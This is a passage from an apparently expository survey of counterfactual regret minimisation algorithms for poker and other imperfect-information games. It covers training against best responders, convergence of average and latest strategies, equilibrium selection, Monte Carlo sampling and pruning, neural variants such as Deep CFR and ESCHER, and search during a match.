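$$\max_{\sigma_1^*} u_1(\sigma_1^*, f(\sigma_1^*)) \;\le\; \max_{\sigma_1^*}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(\sigma_1^*, f(\sigma_1^t)) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(\sigma_1^t, f(\sigma_1^t)) + \varepsilon \;\le\; u_1(\bar\sigma_1, f(\bar\sigma_1)) + \varepsilon.$$

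The first step holds because σ₁* does no better against the answer to σ₁* than against the answer to any other strategy. The middle step is the learner's regret guarantee. The last step uses the menu again: each of the learner's past strategies does no better against the answer to it than against the answer to the average strategy, and averaging over the rounds gives the final term. The learner's average strategy therefore does within ε of the best that any strategy could do against this kind of opponent.

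The length of the menu determines what the learner approaches.

| Other seat | Strategies on the menu | Learner's average strategy approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed player | One | A best response to that player |
| Best responder limited to an abstraction | All that the abstraction allows | The strategy that loses least to such opponents |
| Unlimited best responder | All | The least exploitable strategy available to the learner |

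Davis also trained CFR against programs that learn by sampling its play, including one that uses Monte Carlo tree search. In Leduc hold'em, the resulting fixed strategies did better against tree-search opponents than an equilibrium strategy did.

### Training against a best response

The last row of the table is the algorithm CFR-BR, which Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*. One player learns with CFR, and the other plays a best response to the learner's current strategy on every iteration. The best responder cannot have positive regret, because no fixed strategy could do better than a best response on each iteration. Both inequalities in the equilibrium proof therefore still hold, even though only one player uses CFR.

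CFR-BR is mainly used to correct for abstraction. In ordinary self-play inside an abstraction, neither player can learn to punish the other for treating merged hands alike. In CFR-BR, only the learner uses the abstraction, while the opponent can tell all hands apart, so the learner approaches the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can represent.

Johanson and colleagues first showed that continued self-play in an abstract game can make a strategy more exploitable in the full game. They ran CFR on an abstraction of limit hold'em with 57 million information sets. Exploitability in the full game fell to 277 millibets a hand and then rose to 305, while the solution of the abstract game kept improving. CFR-BR reached 93 with the same abstraction. CFR had produced the least exploitable strategy then known, at 104 millibets, using a much finer abstraction with 5.8 billion information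 sets. CFR-BR reduced this to 41 with that abstraction.

A full best response took 76 days of processor time, too long to repeat on every iteration. Johanson and colleagues therefore sampled some of the public cards, calculated a best response only for the play that followed them, and then discarded it. The opponent used CFR for the early betting rounds. When it used CFR for the first two rounds, it needed about 1 gigabyte of memory, whereas a full CFR opponent without abstraction would have needed 140 terabytes.

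The less exploitable CFR-BR strategies did worse in ordinary matches, losing between 17 and 26 millibets a hand to CFR strategies that used the same abstractions. They also lost more to Hyperborean 2011, a program with a much finer abstraction, than those CFR strategies did. Davis suggests that the learner becomes too cautious because it trains against an opponent that has full access to its strategy and can distinguish situations that the learner cannot. It gives up bets that would be profitable against most opponents to limit its losses to that one.

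To test this, Davis matched one strategy of each kind against best responders with different amounts of information. CFR-BR lost far less to an opponent who could distinguish every hand. But the CFR strategy's larger weaknesses took a more sophisticated opponent to find, so the CFR strategy lost less when the opponent's abstraction was at most twice the size of the learner's, and its advantage grew as the opponent's abstraction became coarser.

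Exploitability is therefore a poor guide to results against opponents who can't find the best response. In an extreme example from Davis, a player who always raises is almost five times as exploitable as one who always folds. But the player who always folds loses the most it can to nearly every opponent, while the one who always raises does so only against an opponent who plays exactly the right counter-strategy.

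In all these cases, the learner's update and its regret guarantee stay the same. Zinkevich and colleagues introduce self-play separately, as the way to compute an equilibrium. Nothing in CFR prevents it from adapting to an opponent. It approaches equilibrium because researchers usually train it against an opponent that keeps correcting its own mistakes. Learning from hands against a real opponent relies on the same guarantee, but is harder because the learner sees only what happened in the hands it played.

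### The average and the latest strategy

The equilibrium proof is about average strategies because regret is a total over many rounds, which can be small even if each round's strategy is far from equilibrium. A learner has no incentive to stay at an equilibrium mixture, because all the actions it mixes earn the same against the other side's equilibrium strategy. In Kuhn poker self-play, for example, a small drift by one player pushes the other towards always calling or always folding with a queen, so the two can circle the equilibrium without settling.

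*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) cites earlier work in which CFR's latest strategy diverges even in rock-paper-scissors. The CFR+ rule and its predictive version do not converge in another game with three actions per player.

CFR-BR is a partial exception, as Johanson and colleagues proved for the version with an exact best responder. Against that opponent, the learner never earns more than the game value, but low regret keeps its average payoff within ε of that value. Bad iterations must therefore be rare, since no iteration can offset them by earning more than the game value. For example, at most one iteration in ten can fall short of the game value by more than 10ε. Stopping at a random iteration therefore gives a good strategy with high probability.

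Last-iterate convergence, in which the latest strategy itself converges, would remove the need for averaging, which requires a second table as large as the table of regrets. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Deep CFR, a version using neural networks, has to train an additional network to represent the average, which introduces further error.

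Ren and colleagues' own method changes the payoffs by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. The modified game has a single equilibrium that the learners move towards. Once they get close, the algorithm makes their current strategy the new reference and begins a new stage. A heavier penalty speeds up each stage but can leave that stage's equilibrium further from the original game's, so Ren and colleagues adjust the weight as exploitability changes. They prove that the latest strategy converges, including in games with a tree structure, but the proof assumes that the learners solve each stage exactly, and in practice the learners solve it only approximately.

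*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) gives the first proof that a form of CFR can, without changing the payoffs, keep total regret below a constant in two-player zero-sum games with a tree structure, so average regret falls as 1/T. At least one of the first T strategy pairs, though not necessarily the last, is also within an amount proportional to 1/√T of equilibrium.

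Li and Huang proved a stronger result for a rule from the same family, in games where each player makes a single choice. The rule's latest strategies converge to one particular equilibrium, even when the game has several. Its step size effectively depends on its accumulated regret, which grows only to a finite limit, so the step size settles. Near a unique equilibrium, the remaining error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round if the final step size is small enough. Li and Huang ran 216 random games, and the final step size was small enough in all 184 where they could measure it.

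The order of updates can determine whether the latest strategies converge. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) halves the prediction in the predictive CFR+ rule. It proves that, with alternating updates, the latest strategies converge to a single equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with one choice per player. It also gives a game in which the same rule, starting from the same strategies, stays a fixed distance from equilibrium if the players update simultaneously. The paper does not prove convergence for poker, but a CFR version of the rule was competitive with leading methods on 15 games with a tree structure.

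These methods can save memory and time, but in self-play they are still designed to approach an equilibrium. The latest strategy is no more tailored to a particular opponent than the average strategy is.

### Choosing among equilibria

Some games have many equilibria, and CFR converges to one without the user choosing which. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with a jack anywhere from never to a third of the time and still be playing an equilibrium strategy. In *Preference-CFR*, Ju, Tellier and colleagues (2025) started CFR from different random strategies, and the first player ended up bluffing with about a fifth of jacks every time. They conjecture that the starting point never affects the final equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but have not proved it.

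Their algorithm lets the user influence the choice. Each action has a preference degree δ of at least 1, which multiplies its positive regret before regret matching:

$$\sigma_i^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{\delta(I,a)\,[R_i^T(I,a)]^+}{\sum_b \delta(I,b)\,[R_i^T(I,b)]^+}.$$

If betting has a preference degree of 5 and checking has 1, a player with equal regrets for both bets five times as often as it checks. Ju and colleagues proved that the average strategies still converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In Kuhn poker, different preferences led to different equilibria. In Leduc hold'em, a preference degree of 10 for raising or for calling made no lasting difference, which suggests that the game may have only one equilibrium.

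To get a distinct style in such a game, the user has to accept some exploitability, and a second parameter sets how much. In two-player no-limit hold'em, Ju and colleagues used both parameters to train an "aggressive" player that prefers raising and a "loose-passive" one that prefers calling to folding. The table shows how often each took the main actions at the first decision, as percentages of all hands.

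| Style | Fold | Call | Raise to 2 big blinds | Raise to 3 big blinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CFR | 5.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Aggressive | 4.2 | 64.8 | 9.8 | 21.1 |
| Loose-passive | 0.3 | 73.3 | 21.7 | 4.7 |

Averaged over both seats, the aggressive player lost about 0.011 big blinds per hand to the standard player, and the loose-passive player lost about 0.006. These losses are small given that the change in style was visible.

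The styles came from the user's preferences and used no information about an opponent. Someone who knew how the opponent played could use the same tool to select a more profitable equilibrium, but the gain would be limited. Against the Kuhn player who folds every card to a bet, the equilibrium that CFR reached on its own would earn the first player about 0.04 of a chip a hand, compared with 1/9 for the equilibrium that bluffs most and 19/18 for a best response.

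### More players and other payoffs

The equilibrium proof also requires a two-player zero-sum game. The two inequalities can be combined because the same $\bar u$ is the first player's gain and the second player's loss. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) shows that if two players' payoffs always sum to within δ of zero and each has an average regret of at most ε, their average strategies still form a 2(ε + δ)-equilibrium. For larger departures from zero-sum, or with three or more players, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

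A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies, one for each player. In this equilibrium, no player would do better on average by committing, before a combination is drawn, to some other strategy while the others follow the draw. When all players have low regret, picking a past round at random and using the strategies played in it approximately satisfies this condition.

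The condition is weak enough to allow obviously bad advice. In one of Gibson's examples, a row player chooses A, B or C and a column player, who always earns zero, chooses a or b. The row player's payoffs are:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 1 |

C always earns the row player at least 1 less than B. Suppose the moderator recommends the pair (A, a) half the time, (B, b) a quarter of the time, and (C, b) the remaining quarter. Following the advice earns the row player 1.25 on average. Ignoring it and always playing B earns only 1, because the column player chooses b only half the time. The recommendations therefore form a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the moderator recommends C, a bad choice, a quarter of the time.

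Averaging can produce a worse strategy because it discards the coordination between players. Suppose two players each choose between two options, and both earn 2 if they match and 0 if they don't. The first player also has a third option that always earns that player 1.5. If they alternate between the two ways of matching, both earn 2 every round and have no regret. But the first player's average strategy picks each of the first two options half the time, so it earns 1 whatever the second player does, less than the 1.5 from the third option. Gibson used a game of this kind to show that play without regret can have a dominated average strategy.

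With three players, even an exact equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player its equilibrium payoff. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that person pays 1 to each of them. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each breaks even on average. If two of them switch to always showing heads, the third, still choosing at random, pays 2 half the time and so loses an average of 1 a round. An equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by changing strategy alone, and here two players changed.

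CFR has nonetheless worked well in poker with more than two players. Gibson proposed a partial explanation: under certain conditions, CFR stops using actions that are always worse than some alternative, including actions that become always worse only once opponents stop making similar mistakes. One condition is that opponents' play leads to the relevant decisions often enough for the regrets to keep changing. The never-bluffing Kuhn player did not meet this condition when the learner held a king. Gibson also suggested using the latest strategy instead of the average with three or more players, since the theorem no longer gives a reason to prefer the average. This halved the memory required and matched the quality of Gibson's three-player hold'em program in a quarter of the time. That program, trained with standard CFR, had won the three-player events at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition.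 Pluribus, which played six-player poker, also had no equilibrium guarantee.

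## Dividing computation across the game tree by sampling and pruning

The original form of CFR visits every position in the game tree on every iteration. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues timed this in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009) on four games with 22 to 98 million positions, and one iteration took 28 to 120 seconds. At the speed they measured in the card game Goofspiel, one iteration on the full game of limit hold'em would take more than 30,000 years.

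The program can skip any part of the tree that the opponent's current strategy never reaches, because its reach weight is zero and skipping it doesn't affect the result. Lanctot and colleagues tested this in latent tic-tac-toe, where a player's move stays hidden until the opponent has made the next one. Their first iteration visited 142 million positions, but some later ones visited only 5 million. They believe that the players found the dominated moves within one or two passes and stopped making them. Brown and Sandholm (2016), in *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning*, report a 30-fold gain from this kind of skipping in some games.

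This method helps only where the opponent's strategy gives some actions a probability of exactly zero. Skipping positions that do affect the result, and correcting for the omission, saves more computation.

### Monte Carlo CFR

Lanctot and colleagues proposed Monte Carlo CFR, which examines only part of the tree on each iteration. The program groups the endings of the game into blocks, which may overlap, and picks one block at random. It then calculates counterfactual values using only the endings in that block. It divides each ending's contribution by the probability that the ending was included, so one that is included one time in a hundred counts a hundred times as much.

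The division keeps the average update correct. Let c(z) be what ending z contributes to the counterfactual value v of some action, so that v is the sum of c(z) over all endings. Let $q_j$ be the probability of picking block $Q_j$, and q(z) the total probability of all the blocks that contain z. The expected value of the sampled estimate $\tilde v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde v] = \sum_j q_j \sum_{z \in Q_j} \frac{c(z)}{q(z)} = \sum_z \frac{c(z)}{q(z)} \sum_{j:\, z \in Q_j} q_j$$

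$$= \sum_z \frac{c(z)}{q(z)}\, q(z) = \sum_z c(z) = v.$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The only requirement is that every ending has some chance of being selected. The program adds the sampled regrets to the same running totals as before and applies regret matching as usual. Plain CFR is the special case in which one block contains every ending.

### Chance, external and outcome sampling

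Chance sampling deals the cards at random and then examines all the betting that could follow. Zinkevich and colleagues used it in their 2007 hold'em experiment. In Kuhn poker, it would divide the thirty endings into six blocks of five, one block for each deal.

External sampling, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, also samples the opponent's actions from the opponent's current strategy. It still tries every action of the player whose regrets it is updating, then makes a separate pass for the other player. The probability of sampling an ending equals the reach weight that CFR would give it, so the two cancel and the program can use the payoffs as they are.

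For example, when the second player in Kuhn poker holds a queen and faces a bet on the first iteration, plain CFR gives calling a regret of 1/12. External sampling reaches this decision in only two passes out of twelve. In one, the first player has the jack, so calling wins 2 chips and folding loses 1. The current strategy calls half the time and folds half the time, which earns 0.5, so calling gets a regret of 1.5. In the other, the first player has the king. Calling loses 2, folding loses 1 and the current strategy loses 1.5, so calling gets a regret of −0.5. The average over all passes is (1.5 − 0.5)/12 = 1/12, the same as in plain CFR, although half of the visits move the strategy towards folding, the wrong direction.

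Outcome sampling plays a single hand and updates only the information sets along the way. The program has to pick the player's own actions at random too, exploring enough that each could be chosen. Lanctot and colleagues found that choosing uniformly at random 60 per cent of the time, and following the current strategy otherwise, worked well in all their games. The program must then divide by the probability with which it chose the player's actions. The opponent's probabilities cancel as long as the opponent's actions are drawn from its own strategy, so the learner doesn't need to know that strategy and can use the method against a live opponent.

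The table shows how long one iteration took in each of the test games. One-card poker is Kuhn poker with a deck of 500 cards. In Goofspiel, players secretly bid numbered cards to win prize cards. Princess and monster is a chase on a small grid where neither player can see the other.

| Game | Positions | Plain CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker | 22.4 million | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
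| Goofspiel | 98.3 million | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 70.4 million | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Princess and monster | 91.8 million | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

The game tree in one-card poker is large almost entirely because there are many possible deals, so fixing one deal leaves very little of the tree to examine. In Goofspiel, external sampling must still try every sequence of the player's own bids, which makes it a thousand times slower than outcome sampling.

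### What sampling does to the guarantee

Sampled updates are noisy, so the program needs more of them. For external sampling, Lanctot and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − p,

$$R_i^T \le \left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{2}{p}}\right)\frac{\Delta_i\, M_i \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Without the bracket, this is also a new bound for plain CFR. It is at least as tight as the 2007 bound, because $M_i$ replaces the number of information sets and is never larger. $M_i$ is the sum of the square roots of the group sizes when the player's information sets are grouped by the player's own earlier actions. In Kuhn poker, this gives 2√3 ≈ 3.5 for the first player and √6 ≈ 2.4 for the second, where the old bound used 6 for both.

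For 95 per cent confidence, the bracketed factor equals 7.3. Since the bound falls with the square root of T, external sampling needs about 54 times as many iterations as plain CFR for the same guarantee. In Goofspiel each iteration was about 730 times faster, so external sampling would still reach the guarantee about 14 times sooner. For outcome sampling, the bound is larger by a further factor of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any ending that the opponent and the cards allow. This factor can be enormous in a long game.

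The measured gains were larger than these bounds suggest. In Goofspiel, both sampling methods needed only a few million visits to positions to bring the two players' combined exploitability below 0.5, while plain CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat plain CFR in all four games, though only narrowly in latent tic-tac-toe. Outcome sampling did best in Goofspiel but was worse than plain CFR in latent tic-tac-toe. Lanctot and colleagues could not say which properties of a game favour which method.

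Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, later proved a bound that grows much more slowly than the 2009 bound as the required confidence rises. Its term for unlucky sampling grows with √log(1/p) instead of √(1/p), where p is the allowed chance of failure. Reducing p from one in a hundred to one in a million makes the old term 100 times larger but the new one only 1.7 times larger. Their proof also covers any regret-minimising rule, not just regret matching, combined with any unbiased estimate. Some of the other combinations they tried beat Monte Carlo CFR in several games.

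### Sampling frequency and weight

The programmer can choose how often the program visits each branch, because the weights correct for the difference. Suppose that, in the Kuhn example, the program visits the queen facing a bet from the jack in ten passes out of twelve instead of one, and gives each visit a tenth of the weight. All the other branches then share two passes in twelve instead of eleven, so they come up 2/11 as often and each visit to them gets 5.5 times the weight.

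| Opponent's card and sampling | Chance per pass | Recorded regret for calling | Average contribution | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, usual frequency | 1/12 | 1.5 | 1/8 | 0.172 |
| Jack, ten times as often | 10/12 | 0.15 | 1/8 | 0.003 |
| King, usual frequency | 1/12 | −0.5 | −1/24 | 0.019 |
| King, 2/11 as often | 1/66 | −2.75 | −1/24 | 0.113 |

The average contributions don't change, so the player still approaches a total regret of 1/12. The jack's contribution becomes 55 times less variable, while the king's becomes about six times more variable. This helps at this decision, where the variance of the total falls by more than a third, but it makes the regrets everywhere else in the game less reliable.

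If the program changed the frequencies but left out the weights, it would sample an opponent's bet with a jack 55 times as often as a bet with a king. It would then solve a different game, in which an opponent who bets is almost always bluffing.

External sampling visits situations that are likely under the strategies the program is computing, and in self-play it uses no data about an actual opponent. A programmer who knew that a future opponent often raised with weak hands could make the program sample those raises more often, but correct weights would cancel out the extra sampling. The program would still approach an equilibrium, with less noise after those raises and more noise elsewhere. The same applies to a program that concentrates its samples on the position it faces during a match. To make the strategy respond to the opponent, the programmer would have to replace the other player's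 strategy with a model of that opponent, and external sampling would then draw actions from the model.

### More even card draws

Independent random draws waste some effort because they repeat some cards and miss others for long stretches. In *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) spread the draws more evenly. Each point in the tree where cards appear gets its own random starting number between 0 and 1. On every visit, the program adds 0.618…, the fractional part of the golden ratio, and drops the whole-number part of the sum. Each card covers a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, and the program picks the card whose share contains the result.

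Suppose two cards are equally likely, with numbers below 0.5 selecting the first and all others selecting the second. Starting from 0, the sequence runs 0, 0.618, 0.236, 0.854, 0.472, 0.090, 0.708, 0.326, 0.944, 0.562, which selects each card five times in ten draws. Independent draws would do so only about a quarter of the time. After N visits, the error in a card's frequency is at most proportional to (log N)/N, whereas with independent draws it is typically proportional to 1/√N.

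Li and colleagues combined this with external sampling and compared it with independent draws over 200 pairs of runs, allowing both methods the same number of visits to positions. Final exploitability was 28 per cent lower in Kuhn poker, 25 per cent in Leduc hold'em and 4 per cent in a small version of Goofspiel. They detected no gain in liar's dice or in four endgames from no-limit hold'em. The new method took no measurable extra time.

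The gains in poker depended on returning to the same chance point many times. In a diagnostic run of 1,000 iterations, the typical chance point came up 678 times in Kuhn poker and 27 times in Leduc hold'em, but only 3 to 10 times in the hold'em endgames. When Li and colleagues drew new starting numbers on every iteration, the advantage disappeared. Goofspiel also had many repeated visits but gained little, so repetition alone is not enough. Li and colleagues suggest that Goofspiel's symmetry cancels out much of the card luck before the sampler can reduce it.

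The method also worked with other update rules. In Leduc hold'em, linear CFR, a form of discounted CFR that weights iteration t by t, reached 43 per cent lower exploitability with the even draws than ordinary CFR did with independent draws. Discounted CFR with its usual settings did slightly worse than ordinary CFR in this test, although it is faster when each iteration covers the whole tree. A rule's speed without sampling therefore does not reliably predict its speed with sampling.

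The even draws come with a weaker guarantee. Each draw on its own has the right probabilities, and the updates are unbiased for any fixed sequence of strategies. But in a real run the strategies depend on earlier draws, which also determine the next one, and this dependence could bias the updates. Li and colleagues bounded the effect at a single point but did not prove that the whole algorithm converges. Drawing new starting numbers before every pass through the tree would restore the standard guarantee, but it would also make the draws independent again.

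### Skipping actions with negative regret

Sampling methods keep exploring every action of the player they are updating, including actions that have done badly for thousands of iterations. In *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2015) showed how to skip such actions temporarily. Regret matching gives an action zero probability until its total regret rises above zero, and the program can calculate the earliest iteration on which that could happen.

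Let U be the best payoff that could follow the action and L the worst payoff that could follow from the decision as a whole. On one iteration, the action's regret can rise by at most U − L multiplied by $\pi_{-i}(I)$, the probability that the opponent and the cards lead to the decision. If that probability is constant, an action with a negative total regret R(I,a) can safely wait for

$$\frac{-R(I,a)}{\pi_{-i}(I)\,(U-L)}$$

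iterations, rounded down. For example, suppose the total is −50, the best payoff after the action is 4 chips and the worst payoff from the decision is −6. If play leads there one time in a hundred, the total can rise by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 per iteration, so the program can ignore the action for 500 iterations. If the opponent starts to lead there more often, the wait becomes shorter, and the program has to keep track of this.

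The action may not stay bad, because the opponent keeps learning. When the wait is over, the program therefore makes a single pass through the skipped branch, using the average of the opponent's strategies over the missed iterations and, for the player's own decisions, a best response to that average. This is possible because the player never entered the branch during the wait, so the player's choices there could not have affected the opponent's regrets. The opponent's updates can skip the branch too, since it has zero reach weight in them.

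The 2015 method made CFR about ten times faster, with a greater speedup in larger games, and kept its convergence guarantee. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence* extended it to save memory as well. When the newer method returns to a skipped branch, it calculates new regrets from a best response to the opponent's average strategy over the whole run, so the program can delete the old regrets as soon as it starts to skip the branch. It can also delete the branch's part of the average strategy once the player's probability of entering the branch is small enough, although this increases exploitability by a limited amount.

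Brown and Sandholm proved that this saves more as the run continues. An action that does worse than the alternatives against every equilibrium strategy falls further behind at a steady rate, so the waits between visits grow in proportion to the length of the run. The number of visits therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of iterations. For example, if each wait doubled the iteration count, an action last examined on iteration 1,000 would need only ten more visits by iteration 1,024,000.

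In Leduc hold'em, the newer method cut memory use by about half. In a larger version with five bet sizes, it cut memory use by a factor of 7 with CFR and 10 with CFR+. With ordinary CFR, it was twice as fast as the 2015 method in the larger game but no faster in standard Leduc. With CFR+, the comparison was mixed and the results were noisy, and the convergence proof for CFR+'s weighted average doesn't cover pruning. The saving depends on the game, and Brown and Sandholm note that some contain nothing to prune.

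*Dynamic Thresholding and Pruning for Regret Minimization* gives the ability to prune as a primary reason that CFR with regret matching is popular. According to Farina and colleagues, Monte Carlo CFR with pruning produced the blueprints for Pluribus and Libratus, which beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. A blueprint is a strategy for the whole game that the program computes before play and refines during play.

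Pruning in self-play can discard an action that would earn a lot from a weak opponent. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium second player folds jacks and calls with kings, so betting a queen loses half a chip on average, while checking it loses a third. After enough iterations of self-play, the program would hardly ever examine the bet. But against the second player who folds every card to a bet, the best response bets every queen. Without that bet, the first player's maximum winnings fall from 19/18 of a chip a hand to 11/18. If the program trained against the player who always folds, betting the queen would have positive regret and the program would not prune it.

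### Neural networks and unvisited situations

A table of regrets has separate entries for each information set, and those entries never change if sampling never reaches that set. In a very large game, the program visits only a small fraction of the information sets, so it needs a way to apply what it has learned to the others. Abstraction does this by merging similar hands in advance, usually with rules written by experts. A neural network can instead learn which situations are similar.

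*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) replaced the table with a network that estimates each action's regret from the player's cards and the betting so far. On each iteration, Deep CFR makes a fixed number of external-sampling passes, 10,000 in the main experiments. It stores the sampled regrets in a large memory and trains a new network on samples from all iterations. The average of an action's stored samples is proportional to its total regret. Regret matching depends only on proportions, so the network's estimates can replace the totals.

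Brown and colleagues tested Deep CFR on flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. The game has more than a billion information sets, and the network had 98,948 parameters. Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind a hand, summed over both players, compared with 47 for neural fictitious self-play, the best earlier neural method. This was about as good as a table-based solution that sorted the information sets into 3.6 million groups. In limit hold'em, Deep CFR lost 11 thousandths of a big blind a hand to a table-based strategy with 330 million groups and won 6 thousandths a hand against one with 3.3 million.

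Network errors affect the guarantee differently from sampling noise. Noise from unbiased samples averages out, but a network may make the same mistake on every iteration. Brown and colleagues proved that, with a large enough memory, the average regret after many iterations is at most about

$$4\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\sqrt{|A_i|\,\Delta\,\epsilon},$$

where Δ is the range of payoffs and ε is the amount by which the network's average squared error exceeds the lowest achievable error. More iterations do not reduce this limit. Since it depends on the square root of ε, halving it requires a network with a quarter of the excess error.

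Their experiments fit this pattern. Using fewer passes per iteration slowed learning but did not change final exploitability. Training the network for fewer steps did not slow learning at first, but exploitability levelled off at a higher value. Final exploitability was also about 50 per cent higher when they kept training one network instead of starting afresh each time, perhaps because the old network got stuck as its target changed. When they kept only the most recent samples, exploitability started to rise once the memory was full. The equilibrium proof relies on regrets from the whole run, and discarding samples removed some of them.

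Deep CFR's external sampling tries every action of one player, which is impractical in games with many actions per turn. Outcome sampling avoids this, but its importance weights can become very large. If a player chooses at random among three actions at each of ten decisions, any one sequence has a probability of 1 in 59,049, so the program multiplies that hand's result by up to 59,049. Networks have great difficulty learning from such large values.

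*ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removes these weights. It trains a second network to estimate the value of each action in a complete situation, including the information hidden from the players, and uses these estimates directly as the action values in its regrets. When it updates a player, it samples that player's actions by a fixed rule, such as uniformly at random, and the opponent's from the opponent's current strategy.

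As a result, ESCHER visits some information sets more often than others and doesn't correct for it. With exact value estimates, the expected update at an information set is the correct regret multiplied by the probability that the fixed rule leads the player there. This probability is the same for every action and every iteration, so it doesn't affect regret matching. If it changed between iterations, some iterations would have more influence than others. The mixture of hidden cards within each information set remains correct because the opponent's actions still come from the opponent's strategy. The unweighted Kuhn program above would have got this mixture wrong, misjudging how often a bettor holds the jack.

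In Leduc hold'em, the variance of the estimated regrets was 5.3 with ESCHER, 2,200 with ordinary outcome sampling, and 280 with DREAM, an earlier neural method that kept the weights. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players do not see each other's moves, it was 0.26 with ESCHER and 46 million with DREAM. McAleer and colleagues also tested dark chess, in which players see only part of the board. ESCHER won over 90 per cent of its games against DREAM and neural fictitious self-play, neither of which did better than chance against a player making random moves. Dark chess is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so these results don't show how close ESCHER came to equilibrium. ESCHER's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the value network, and the bound loosens if the fixed rule rarely reaches some information sets.

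Like DREAM, the neural discounted and predictive methods of Xu and colleagues use value estimates only as a baseline and sample the difference between the baseline and the actual result. A poor estimate therefore adds noise to the sampled values but doesn't bias them. Xu and colleagues preferred this to ESCHER's approach because accurate value estimates take a long time to train. Their methods train each new network on the previous network's discounted totals and the latest regret samples, then clear those samples, so they don't need to store samples from the whole run. This saves training time, but errors in one network's totals can carry over into the next.

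Xu and colleagues tested their methods in flop hold'em against five rule-based players with different levels of aggression, caution and bluffing. Over 20,000 matches, the discounted version won an average of 11.6 chips and the predictive version 11.3, while DREAM lost 2.0 and an outcome-sampling version of Deep CFR lost 7.8. Training was entirely self-play, so each method used the same strategy against all five players.

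## Concentrating on the current position during a match

When a program keeps computing during a match, the opponent's moves affect what it computes. Each bet or public card rules out large parts of the game tree, so the program can spend its time on what remains. It assumes the opponent will play well from that point on, and usually doesn't estimate how this particular opponent plays. It therefore gives the same reply to two people who have made the same bets, even if one bluffs constantly and the other never does.

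A chess program can analyse the current position and ignore the positions that might have arisen instead. In a game with hidden information, doing this can give the wrong answer.

### Why a position cannot be solved alone

*Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015) illustrates the problem, known as non-locality, with a small game. A coin toss selects one of two branches. The first player chooses left or right without seeing the result. In one branch, the game then ends, and the first player receives 1 for left and 0 for right. In the other, the second player also chooses left or right, without having seen the first player's choice. The second player loses 3 to the first player if the choices match and nothing if they differ.

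Let x be the probability that the second player picks left. The first player earns

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3x \ \text{ from left,} \qquad \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3(1-x) \ \text{ from right.}$$

The two are equal when x = 1/3, and both are then worth 1, so the second player should pick left a third of the time and right two thirds. If the second player picked left half the time, the first player would always go left and earn 1.25. The second player's mix depends on the payment of 1 in the other branch, which can no longer occur once the second player has a decision to make. If the payment were 2, the second player should pick left only a sixth of the time.

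A search that starts from the second player's decision cannot find this mix, even with correct beliefs about the hidden choice. In equilibrium the first player goes left half the time, so the second player loses 1.5 on average with left, right or any mix of the two. The second player's equilibrium mix also has to remove the first player's incentive to change strategy earlier in the game.

### Online Outcome Sampling

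Lisý and colleagues dealt with this by starting every sample at the beginning of the game, no matter how far the match has progressed. Their algorithm, Online Outcome Sampling, adapts outcome sampling, the form of Monte Carlo CFR that follows one hand at a time. The new algorithm starts with a single information set in memory, adds at most one more per sample, and plays at random beyond the stored part of the game.

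During the match, the program directs a fixed share of its samples towards the current position and lets the rest cover any part of the game. It can target either its own information set, which means dealing itself the cards it holds, or the public situation, which includes every combination of private cards that fits the betting so far. Targeting the information set is more focused, but the simulated opponent then trains mostly against the program's real cards and may for a while play as if it knew them.

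If some samples can still reach any part of the game, every ending can be selected, and the usual weighting by sampling probability makes the strategy converge to an equilibrium as search time grows. In the coin-toss game, samples from the finished branch would be rare, but each would have a large weight and would help pull the second player's mix towards 1/3.

When the target changes during the match, these weights cause a problem. Suppose that 1,000 of the first million samples reach the current position, so each has a weight of 1,000. Half of the next million reach it because the program now aims there, so each has a weight of 2. The first 1,000 samples, taken when both strategies were still poor, would count as much as the next 500,000. Lisý and colleagues therefore rescale the updates so that each sample has a similar weight at the current position.

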